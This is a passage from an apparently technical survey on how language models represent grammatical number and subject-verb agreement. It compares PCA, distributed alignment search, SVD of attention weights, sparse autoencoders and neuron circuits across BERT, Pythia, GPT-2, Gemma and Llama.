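Erasure can show that a model depends on some information, but it can at most reduce the model's accuracy to chance. If the erased directions encode number, writing the opposite number into them should make the model produce the wrong verb form almost every time. Hao and Linzen (2023) tried this in BERT in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*.

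They collected 4,000 activations at subject nouns, half of them singular, and found *k* perpendicular directions b_1, …, b_k with the same rounds of probing. They then changed each activation h to

h′ = h − α Σ_j (h · b_j) b_j.

Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along the directions, which should push accuracy towards 50% by erasing the information there. Setting α = 2 changes the sign of each coordinate along the directions, which should push accuracy towards 0% by reversing that information.

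The test sentences had a relative clause before the verb, as in "The author that the teacher admires is happy". BERT chose the right form of *be* in 91.7% of them. After the change at all positions in layer 8, with eight directions and α = 5, it chose the wrong form in 84.6%. The largest effect in an earlier study with similar data was 35 percentage points. Hao and Linzen got similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

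Setting α = 5 turns a coordinate of 1 into −4, four times as far from zero as its mirror image, −1. Smaller values of α gave the same pattern with weaker effects, so the main figure shows the effect of a strong push and overstates what an ordinary change of subject does to the activation. The push is unlikely to have simply broken the model. When Hao and Linzen applied the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT was no worse at predicting them. The same change along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 53 on average.

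The position of the change mattered as much as its direction. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only *author* reveals that the subject is singular, and changing that one position in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb *admires* also reveals it. Making the change at *author*, or at both *author* and *admires*, had no effect in this sentence because BERT had spread the information to other words too.

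A failed intervention is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Hao and Linzen found that directions learned at the subject had no effect on accuracy in BERT's last three layers, but directions learned at the masked verb reduced it to 7.6% at layer 12. The first result alone could have suggested that BERT no longer encoded number linearly in those layers.

Both BERT studies judged directions by their effect on the output, but they searched for directions that a probe could read well. Such a search could miss a direction that has a large effect but is hard to read, or return one that is easy to read but has no effect.

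### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, closes this gap by searching for a direction based on its effect on the output. It needs minimal pairs and the verb each sentence should take.

1. **Rotate.** Multiply the activation h by a rotation matrix R. This describes the same vector with new axes and preserves all lengths and angles. If a is the first row of R, the first new coordinate is h · a.
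2. **Swap.** Run the model on a source sentence, such as "The authors near the senators", and on a destination sentence, "The author near the senators". Replace the first new coordinate of the destination activation with that of the source, leave the others alone, and rotate back. The result is h′ = h_dest + ((h_src − h_dest) · a) a, the same formula as for patching along a fixed direction.
3. **Compute the loss.** Let the model finish its calculation from h′ and read off the probability of the source's verb. The loss is −log p(*are*), summed over the training pairs. It is small when the swap makes the model continue the singular sentence with a plural verb.
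4. **Adjust the direction.** Calculate how the loss would change if a turned slightly, and turn it in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights of the model stay fixed, so only the rotation learns.
5. **Evaluate.** After many such steps, fix a and measure the effect of the swap on pairs that were not used for training.

To find a subspace of several dimensions, the method swaps that many coordinates at once. When it swaps a single coordinate, only the first row of R affects the result.

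A made-up example shows how choosing a direction by its effect on the output can give a different result from PCA. Suppose that for a singular subject, a head outputs (0, 0) with a singular distractor and (0, 6) with a plural one, and that for a plural subject it outputs (2, 0) and (2, 6). PC1 is the second axis, which has 90% of the variance and separates singular from plural distractors. Swapping the second coordinate between the two sentences of a minimal pair changes nothing, because they have the same distractor and so the same second coordinate. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 6) into (2, 6), the output for a plural subject. If later layers use the first coordinate to choose the verb, gradient descent will turn the direction a towards the first axis, even though that axis accounts for only 10% of the variance.

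### DAS and PCA on agreement

Arora and colleagues compared DAS with other methods in CausalGym, using the residual stream of the Pythia models. For each task, they sampled 200 pairs and used each in both directions, for a total of 400 training examples. They trained DAS for 100 steps, with four examples per step. The evaluation used another 50 pairs, also in both directions, that shared no sentences with the training set.

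The measure of effect is the drop in the logit difference between the destination's verb and the source's verb. Zero means that the swap did nothing. Arora and colleagues tried several positions in every layer, kept the best position in each, and averaged over the layers. These are the results for the three subject-verb agreement tasks in pythia-1b, where the last row shows the effect of swapping the whole activation:

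| Direction | Prepositional phrase | Subject relative clause | Object relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 5.81 | 6.62 | 5.30 |
| Probe | 4.78 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| Difference of averages | 3.86 | 4.24 | 3.72 |
| Clustering | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| PC1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole activation | 4.91 | 5.51 | 4.44 |

PC1 does better than a random direction, but it has only about a tenth of the effect of the difference of averages, probably because other things, such as the identity of the nouns, vary more than number in the residual stream. PC1 came much closer to the other methods in the sentiment experiments of Tigges and colleagues. It also did well on the benchmark task of choosing whether a sentence that starts with *No* or *The* should continue with *ever* or *never*, where it reached 6.67, close to the probe's 7.14. Its effect on a given task depends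 on whether the relevant variable dominates the variance.

These results are consistent with the Gemma experiments, which applied PCA to the output of one selected head, but they show that PCA's success there depended largely on selecting that head. On the three smallest Pythia models, averaging the first two to five components was no better than using PC1 alone.

DAS has the largest effects in the table, but it is also the only method that used the model's output during training. To find out how much this helped, Arora and colleagues gave every method a control task. They kept the same sentence pairs but replaced the two verbs with *dog* and *give*, so a successful swap would have to make the model output *give* instead of *dog*. No mechanism in the model should link the number of the subject to these words. A method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control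 task.

On agreement across a prepositional phrase, the probe had a selectivity of 6.26, the difference of averages 5.00, DAS 4.74 and PC1 0.47. Selectivity can exceed the original effect when the swap moves the arbitrary words the opposite way. DAS no longer led the other supervised methods, but all three still scored far above PC1. The control therefore weakens the case for DAS much more than the case for using labels.

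### Eighteen neurons and one head in pythia-1b

The most detailed application to number is Yao and colleagues' study of pythia-1b. In that model, head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Before looking for a direction in this head, they identified the neurons that supply it with the subject's grammatical number and those that act on its output.

They ranked the neurons by relevance patching, which multiplies each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the preference for the correct verb depends on it. This is fast but approximate, so they used it only to propose candidates. They added a few neurons whose output pointed along number directions that DAS had found in the residual stream. This gave 21 neurons, and they dropped three whose removal made almost no difference.

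Of the 18 remaining neurons, ten detect plurals at the subject noun, in layers 1 to 12. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. These neurons respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that have no number. The other eight neurons act later, at the position where the model predicts the verb. Of the strongest two, one activates for plural subjects and promotes *are*, *were* and *have*, while the other activates for singular subjects and promotes *is*, *was* and *has*.

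Five of the eight neurons after the head work against agreement, and ablating them together widened the gap in favour of the correct verb by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept these neurons in the circuit because they wanted to describe what the model does, and leaving them out would have made the circuit look more effective than it is.

The head and the 18 neurons together have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. When Yao and colleagues intervened on the head and every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, they got 83% and 88%. The small circuit carries nearly all of the signal on this route. It does not include the weaker route through layer 15, the neurons at the preposition, or the MLP of the first layer, which may be where the model first builds the representation of number. Yao and colleagues also made several judgement calls in constructing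 the circuit, and they do not claim that it is the smallest or best possible one.

All of these components came from sentences with a prepositional phrase, so the next tests used other material. The natural examples were 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles, such as "The walls of the nave are". Yao and colleagues wrote a counterpart with the opposite number for each one by hand.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
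|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No words between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was also 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verbs. But it fell to 42% when a single adverb was added, as in "The guard near the doctors often", and the model on average still favoured the original verb after the swap. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons after the head work only when the prediction directly follows a noun. These tests of the whole circuit make it plausible that the direction inside the head would also carry over to new sentences, but they do not test the direction separately.

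### One dimension of the head

To find that direction, Yao and colleagues applied DAS to the head's value output, the 256-entry average that W_O turns into the head output. A direction v in this space corresponds to the direction W_O v in the residual stream. They trained on the 400 minimal pairs with the prepositional phrase, going through them five times, and repeated the training from three random starting points. On the 192 test pairs, where the gap without any intervention is +3.48, the averages were:

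| Part of the head's output | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | +1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The DAS direction | +1.01 | 70.9% | −1.50 | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | +3.64 | −4.5% | +3.71 | −3.3% |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the study. Swapping the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened the preference for the original verb. If this direction were just one of many with a large effect, that swap would also have shifted the preference toward the other verb.

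One dimension has a larger effect than all 256 together because the others have a slightly opposing effect. Subtracting their 3.3% from the one dimension's 71.5% gives 68.2%, close to the figure for the whole head. A search for the largest possible effect would tend to leave out any opposing part, so the search itself may explain some of the three- or four-point surplus.

The standard errors across the three training runs were 0.03 percentage points or less, so the random starting point made almost no difference to the size of the effect. The experiment shows that a single direction is enough for this head on these sentences. Whether PCA would have found that direction is unknown, because Yao and colleagues do not compare it with the first principal component of the same outputs.

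### How the route changed during training

Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many stages of training, and Yao and colleagues used these to follow the agreement mechanism as it formed. After 512 training steps, the model still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it got both sentences right in 99.0% of the pairs, compared with 94.8% for the finished model. Judged by its answers, the model had learned agreement within the first 2% of training and changed little afterwards.

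Inside the model, a great deal changed. The table gives the lower of necessity and sufficiency for the three most important heads:

| Training step | L15H2 | L15H7 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.4% | 42.5% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 30.7% | 49.4% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 18.0% | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 15.1% | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 54.9% |
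| 143,000 | 14.2% | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The head that carries most of the signal in the finished model contributed almost nothing to agreement when the model first mastered it. The two heads in layer 15 read number almost entirely from the subject noun. L13H7 also reads it from the preposition, and does so increasingly toward the end of training.

The neurons at the subject noun changed too. At step 2,000, it took the 555 highest-ranked ones to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. At step 18,000 it took 21, and in the finished model it took 31. Many of the same neurons stayed important throughout, but most of their effect went through L15H7 early in training and through L13H7 by the end. Yao and colleagues showed this by changing a neuron while holding one head's input from that position at its original value. The part of the neuron's effect that disappeared must have passed through that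 head.

They repeated the analysis on ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m that differ only in their random starting conditions. In six of the ten, the leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. In the finished models, the leading head's score ranged from 32% to 88%, so in some runs no single head carries half of the signal. In those models, a direction in one head's output would account for only a small part of agreement, no matter how well a method found it.

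These comparisons swap or ablate whole components and involve no learned direction. That is an advantage here because Arora and colleagues found that DAS can produce effects even before a model has learned anything. A DAS direction at step 1,000 would therefore be weak evidence that a mechanism existed at that point.

### What the method requires

Choosing a direction by its effect takes more preparation than PCA, because someone has to know which variable to look for and label every sentence for it. DAS can refine a hypothesis about number, but it will not reveal that a head also carries tense unless someone tests for tense. With PCA, an unexpected property might appear on the first or second component.

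DAS also needs paired inputs. These are easy to generate for number, although Yao and colleagues had to restrict themselves to nouns that are a single token in both singular and plural. No such pairs exist for a property like the need for reasoning. PCA itself doesn't need pairs, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already used minimal pairs to find the Gemma head by patching.

The direction found also depends on which output the experimenter chooses. A direction trained to turn *is* into *are* is the one that matters for verbs, but English number also decides between *himself* and *themselves*, and a model could use other directions for that. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, so one direction may not serve every purpose.

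Finally, a search that optimises the effect can overfit. The risk depends partly on the number of dimensions DAS can search, which in pythia-1b is 2,048 for the residual stream and 256 for a head's output. Held-out pairs guard against a direction that works only for the training nouns. They are less useful against a direction that makes the model do something it would never do by itself, since that direction may work just as well on new sentences. The *dog* and *give* control addresses that problem, but Yao and colleagues do not report one for L13H7. The best safeguard in their study is that swapping the whole head, which involves no search, has nearly the same effect as swapping the direction.

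## The case for reading directions from weights or sparse dictionaries

PCA and DAS both find a direction using sentences that a researcher has chosen, and other sentences might give a different direction. A head's weights are the same for every input, so some researchers look for directions in the weights instead. Others doubt that a few perpendicular axes are enough, so they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from a large amount of general text. The SAE describes each activation with a few directions from a dictionary of thousands.

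### The channels of a head

A head's output is h = W_O W_V x̄, where x̄ is the average of the residual stream vectors that the head reads, weighted by attention. The product M = W_O W_V is a single matrix, and singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into a sum:

M = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, so that h = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · x̄) u_k.

The v_k are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the u_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and sorted from largest to smallest. Each term works like a channel that measures how much of v_k the input contains, multiplies the result by σ_k, and writes it along u_k. A head in pythia-1b has at most 256 channels.

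PCA software often uses an SVD too, but of the data rather than the weights. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs x̄, the outputs have the covariance matrix M C Mᵀ. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the principal components would be the u_k in the same order. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so the two methods can give different results. Suppose a head has two channels, with singular values 5 and 2, and its inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along v_1 and 1 along v_2. The output variance is then (5 × 0.1)² = 0.25 along u_1 and (2 × 1)² = 4 along u_2, so PC1 is u_2 even though the first channel has the larger singular value.

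A head's second matrix, Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where it attends. Before the softmax, the attention score between positions *i* and *j* is x_iᵀ Ω x_j. The SVD of Ω splits this score into terms that each pair a direction at *i* with a direction at *j*.

### Why singular vectors might match features

Most of the evidence that singular vectors are meaningful concerns Ω. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as one where John hands a drink to someone and the next word should be *Mary*. Each attention score in this model is a sum of 64 terms. Franco and Crovella set aside as noise the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Which terms remained depended on the input, so the weights supply candidate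 directions, but finding the ones a head is using requires running the model on an actual sentence.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tries to explain this pattern with a toy model. The model stores 20 features as vectors in 10 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. It is trained to recover the features from their sum, and to make a head attend when feature w_0 is present at the attending position and feature w_1 at the other. After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along w_0 and w_1.

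The explanation takes three steps:

1. The score w_0ᵀ Ω w_1 has to be large, while the score w_iᵀ Ω w_1 has to be small for every other feature w_i. This pulls the vector Ωw_1 towards w_0.
2. By the same reasoning, Ωᵀw_0 points roughly along w_1.
3. Applying one matrix after the other therefore returns w_1 to its own direction, ΩᵀΩw_1 ≈ αw_1. A vector with this property is a singular vector of Ω.

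This explains the case of one pair of features. Several pairs are harder to explain, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and features need not be. In the toy model, training changed the directions of the features so that those relevant to the head became perpendicular to the rest, which also made them easier to recover from the sum. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 relevant features matched singular vectors.

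Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of an attention score. In Pythia-160M, this pattern emerged during training, and in the finished model one to four terms were typically enough for the heads they studied. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so it does not come from the singular values alone. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so taking only the top singular vector could miss them.

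It is uncertain whether the explanation extends to grammatical number, because the 2026 theorems concern only Ω and the head writes the subject's number through M. Ω could contain a feature that helps the head find the subject, and training might align the channels of M with features for similar reasons, but the theorems do not cover that second case.

### Flipping pronouns in GPT-2

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, examined M, along with Ω and the MLP weights. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with *he* or *she*. They computed the singular directions of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. With about 3% of the directions left, accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for the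 full model. The directions came from the weights, but their selection depended on the model's output, as it does in DAS.

The selection was necessary because a channel can have a large singular value and promote gendered words while barely distinguishing cases where the right answer is *he* from those where it is *she*. For example, the strongest channel of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes *her*, *herself* and similar words, but its average activation v_k · x̄ was 0.755 for *he* and 0.774 for *she*. Its mask value fell almost to zero. A channel in layer 10 with a singular value of only 9.15 averaged −0.273 for *he* and 0.652 for *she*, and it kept a mask value of 1.

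Ahmad and colleagues tested the gender channels by replacing the channels' activations with their averages for the opposite gender. They multiplied the resulting change by a scale factor and added it to the final residual stream, just before the model computes the logits. The logit difference below is the correct pronoun's logit minus the opposite pronoun's, and the flip rate is the share of correct predictions that changed to the opposite pronoun.

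| Scale | Logit difference, *he* sentences | Flipped to *she* | Logit difference, *she* sentences | Flipped to *he* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

The scale 1 row is the most informative because at that scale the channels take values that are normal for the other gender. A full reversal would move the logit difference by about 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37. The swap moved it by 3.63 for *he* and 1.83 for *she*, a sufficiency of roughly 68% and 34%. The perfect flip rates at scale 5 are weaker evidence, because this late in the model, a large enough push along any direction that favours one pronoun will give that pronoun the higher logit.

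Gender also involved more than one channel, and the swap changed several channels in different heads. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped only the masculine channels in *he* sentences, 8.9% of the predictions flipped at scale 1, compared with 2.8% when they swapped only the feminine channels in *she* sentences.

The same experiment hints at a signal for grammatical number. In head 7 of layer 9, the strongest channel promotes *they* and *their*, and the next one promotes *he* and *his*. The *they* channel had a negative activation for both genders, so the channel lowered the scores of the plural pronouns, as a number signal should when the subject is singular. But every subject in the task was singular, so the results do not show whether the sign changes for plural subjects.

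### What the weights would reveal about number

If number were one channel of the main agreement head in Gemma 2B, one of the v_k would match the difference between the head's inputs for singular and plural subjects, and the corresponding u_k would be the number direction. The words u_k promotes might not be enough to identify it, because most of the direct effect on the verb comes from later MLPs. Comparing u_k with the input weights of neuron 2069 would be a better check, because that neuron responds to this head's output with opposite signs for singular and plural subjects.

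SVD of the head's weights would do better than PC1 when the distractor causes more variance than the subject, because it would still list the number channel if the head represents the two separately. It could also reveal channels that the chosen sentences never activate.

However, a head may have no such channel. If the difference between singular and plural inputs is spread over ten of the v_k, the output difference will be a mixture of ten u_k, and none of them will be the number direction. PC1 could still match that mixture, because it is computed from the outputs that actually occur. When channels have equal singular values, any rotation among them gives an equally valid decomposition, so the individual vectors have no special meaning. Even when a number channel exists, someone still has to pick it out of up to 256 channels, which requires sentences and usually labels too.

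### A dictionary instead of axes

SVD and PCA both produce perpendicular directions, so they can find at most 256 in a 256-dimensional space. People who favour SAEs think that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. This is possible if only a few features are active at a time, because overlapping directions then seldom interfere.

Suppose each input contains exactly one of three unit vectors, which lie 120° apart in a plane and occur equally often. The variance is the same in every direction in the plane, so PCA cannot single out any of the three vectors. A dictionary with three entries could describe each input exactly, with a single entry active.

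Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an SAE's description of an activation x as

x = b + Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + ε(x).

Here the v_i are the dictionary's directions, called features, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error. A small network computes the coefficients f_i from x. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. For any given number of directions, the leading principal components reconstruct the centred data with the least squared error, but PCA has no penalty that drives most coefficients to zero.

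A sparse dictionary can also give many more directions than PCA. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. In Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 entries, each SAE had 32,768 features, compared with at most 512 principal components.

They also object to methods, such as DAS, that require the researcher to know the answer in advance. An SAE learns its features without labels, and a person can then read the texts that activate each feature. Crowdworkers in their study found these features much easier to interpret than individual neurons.

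### Agreement circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of every layer in Pythia-70M. The attention output is the sum over all heads in a layer, so the dictionaries trained on it do not isolate a single head. They used minimal pairs to estimate how much each feature affects the choice of verb. Some pairs had no distractor, and others had a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. In one version, the verb to predict was inside the relative clause.

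Testing every feature by patching would take too long. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, and kept the features with the largest effects as the circuit. They judged it by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the average preference for one verb form over the other. The experimenter keeps the circuit and mean-ablates everything else, and "nothing" means that all the nodes are ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full preference.

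Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the agreement behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. *RelP* (2025), which introduced the relevance patching method that Yao and colleagues later used, repeats this contrast with the same SAEs. Ablating a few feature nodes was also enough to eliminate the behaviour.

These figures make the SAEs look somewhat better than they are. A circuit can include an SAE's error term, which counts as one node but is a whole vector that could carry a lot of information. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. When they removed the error terms of the residual stream SAEs, the model's performance suffered severely. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on, because features in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words, which can differ between the training and test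 sentences.

Marks and colleagues described one circuit in detail, for agreement across a relative clause. In one pathway, features detect the number of the subject and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the start of a phrase or clause help carry the number to the end of that phrase or clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases overlapped considerably with this one. To keep the feature count manageable, they set a high threshold, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so their readable account covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

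### The reply from plain neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons because they think the earlier comparison used the wrong "neurons". Marks and colleagues applied the word to any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of MLP outputs. Those coordinates are arbitrary axes, because an MLP's output has no privileged basis. The values inside the MLP do have one, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each value separately.

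Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of agreement sentence, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. Circuits made of the inner values were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. SAE features still had a small advantage, but it disappeared when they estimated the effects with relevance patching. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the preference for the correct verb. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

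The figures of 100 features and 200 neurons come from different models and use different standards of success, so they don't show which description is smaller. The comparison within Llama is fairer, and there neurons did as well as SAE features trained on the same MLPs. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so they have no error term and need no extra training.

This result weakens the case for using SAEs on MLPs, but it does not provide a replacement for them on head outputs. No nonlinear function acts separately on the entries of a head's value vectors, so those entries are as arbitrary as the coordinates of an MLP's output. If one direction in one head encoded grammatical number, a neuron circuit would include the neurons that supply the signal and those that respond to it. The direction would appear only indirectly, in the weights that connect those neurons to the head.

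An SAE trained on that head's outputs could find the number direction. Since the coefficients f_i in a typical SAE cannot be negative, it might learn separate features for singular and plural, pointing in roughly opposite directions, whereas PC1 represents both on a single axis. The SAE would do better than PC1 if the head also carried tense, topic and other information, because number would not need to have the largest variance. It would do worse if the dictionary divided number among many narrow features, such as one for plural people and another for plural objects. Arora and colleagues (2026) list this splitting among the known defects of SAEs. Steering with one such feature would change only part of the number signal, while PC1 could capture what the narrow features have in common.

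## Does the largest variance fall on the variable?

PC1 separated singular from plural subjects in the outputs of one Gemma head, but in the residual stream of pythia-1b it had only about a tenth of the effect of the difference between the class averages. PC1 can be the number direction only if number makes the activations vary more than anything else does. That depends on the gap between the two classes, the share of plural sentences, and how much sentences within a class differ.

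### When PC1 points along number

As before, d is the average plural output minus the average singular output, and p is the share of plural sentences. Measured from the overall average, the singular average is at −pd and the plural average is at (1 − p)d. These two displacements alone produce the covariance

(1 − p)p² ddᵀ + p(1 − p)² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

Sentences also vary around the average of their own class. If S_w is the covariance within the classes, averaged over both in proportion to their size, the covariance matrix that PCA works with is

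S = S_w + p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

PC1 points along d when two conditions hold. Within the classes, variation along d must be uncorrelated with variation in the perpendicular directions, because otherwise d is not an eigenvector of S. The total variance along d must also be larger than the variance in any perpendicular direction.

Suppose the class averages lie 4 units apart and the variance along d within each class is 1. With equally many singular and plural subjects, number adds 0.25 × 4² = 4 to that variance, for a total of 5. Suppose the outputs also vary in one perpendicular direction because of a nuisance variable, meaning a variable other than the one of interest, such as which noun is the subject.

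| Share of plurals | Variance along d | Variance of the nuisance | PC1 points along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | d |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | the nuisance |
| 10% | 2.44 | 4 | the nuisance |

In all three cases the class averages are 4 standard deviations apart, so anyone with labels could easily find the number direction. The first and last rows could describe the same head, since they differ only in the mix of sentences. With a nuisance variance of 4, PC1 switches to the nuisance direction when fewer than 25% of the subjects are plural.

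A correlation within the classes has a less obvious effect. Take the balanced case with a nuisance variance of 4, and let the nuisance and the variation along d have a covariance of 1 within each class. This could happen if nouns for people, for example, shifted the output along the nuisance and also slightly towards the plural side. PC1 then lies at an angle θ from d, with

tan 2θ = (2 × 1) / (5 − 4) = 2,

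which makes θ about 32°. Along this PC1 the class averages are only 3.4 units apart, and the standard deviation within each class grows from 1 to 1.65, so the separation drops from 4 standard deviations to about 2.1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off lies midway, about 15% of the sentences fall on the wrong side instead of 2%. A plot would still show two groups, and nothing in it would reveal that a better direction exists. The best direction for telling the classes apart is tilted 14° from d the opposite way, which cancels some of the shared variation and gives a separation of 4.6 standard deviations.

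### How many sentences PCA needs

These calculations use the true covariance, but a researcher only has a sample. Suppose a head's output has D = 256 dimensions, with a within-class variance of 1 in every direction, and let ℓ = p(1 − p)‖d‖² = 4 be the variance that number adds along d. With unlimited data, PC1 would match d exactly. In a sample of n sentences, the measured covariance between d and any other axis will be slightly off zero, typically by √((1 + ℓ)/n). This tilts PC1 towards that axis by roughly the same amount divided by ℓ. Each tilt is small, but there are 255 of them, and adding up their squares gives

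tan²θ ≈ (D/n)(1 + ℓ) / ℓ².

This is too optimistic when D is not much smaller than n. A standard result from random matrix theory, for what statisticians call the spiked covariance model, corrects it to

tan²θ = (D/n)(1 + ℓ) / (ℓ² − D/n).

For comparison, the difference of averages has an error of tan²θ = (D/n)/ℓ when the classes are balanced.

| Sentences | Angle between PC1 and d | Angle between the measured difference of averages and d |
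|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57° | 49° |
| 100 | 44° | 39° |
| 1,000 | 16° | 14° |

Most of the error comes from having few sentences and many dimensions. Using labels reduces the error by only a few degrees here, because grammatical number already has the largest variance. With 16 sentences or fewer, the denominator is zero or negative and PC1 is nearly perpendicular to d.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used 50 English examples in one version of their paper, but their PC1 may have been off by less than 57°. A real head's outputs probably vary substantially in far fewer than 256 directions, and the gap between the classes may be larger. With a gap of 10 instead of 4, the same formula gives 25° for 50 sentences.

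Sampling error also matters when a nuisance has nearly as much variance as number. If number has variance 5, the nuisance has variance 4, and the two have no true correlation, chance correlations in a sample of 100 sentences typically tilt PC1 about 20° towards the nuisance. Computing PC1 separately on two random halves of the sentences tests for this problem. If the two directions differ widely, the sample is too small or the leading variances are too close.

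### Features that a network uses equally but represents unequally

PCA would still be a reasonable guide if the variables a model uses tended to have large variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks on tasks that required the networks to use known variables. One network received 32 binary inputs and had to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network got both answers right on every held-out input.

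The researchers then looked at the activations in the last layer before the output. The network computes both answers from these activations with one linear step, so the two features play the same role there. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than guessing. The hard answers improved only when at least four components were kept.

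The hard feature affected the network's answers despite its small variance. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added it to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. This reversed the network's answers for that feature without affecting its other answers, except when the change to the activations was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two classes were closer together.

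Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Hard features can also take several forms inside a network, because there are different ways to break the calculation into steps, and this spreads their variance over more directions.

Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to rare features receiving fewer training updates. Part of the difference would arise even if the distance between the classes were the same, because the factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones.

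The experiment closest to grammatical number, by Lampinen and colleagues, used transformers that had to report facts about artificially generated English sentences, such as which noun was the subject and whether it was plural. Near the output, the nouns' identity explained much more variance than their grammatical number. The researchers suggest this is because a noun's identity has many possible values and its number has only two. The same could be true of a language model's residual stream, where a noun's identity affects the prediction of many later words.

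The researchers trained these small networks to report each feature separately, and the imbalance did not always favour the easy feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first, and certain training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. So a variable that a model uses might have a large or small variance. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the same problem may affect SAEs, because training them to minimise squared reconstruction error also rewards capturing high-variance features first.

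### Weighting variance by its effect on the output

A method can correct for this by taking into account how strongly the output responds to each direction. Schiffman (2026) does so with Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), which he introduces in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers simplify a system by keeping the internal states that its inputs can change and its outputs depend on. For a language model, ACE works as follows:

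1. Record the activations for *n* sentences, subtract their mean, and stack the results as the rows h_i of a matrix H.
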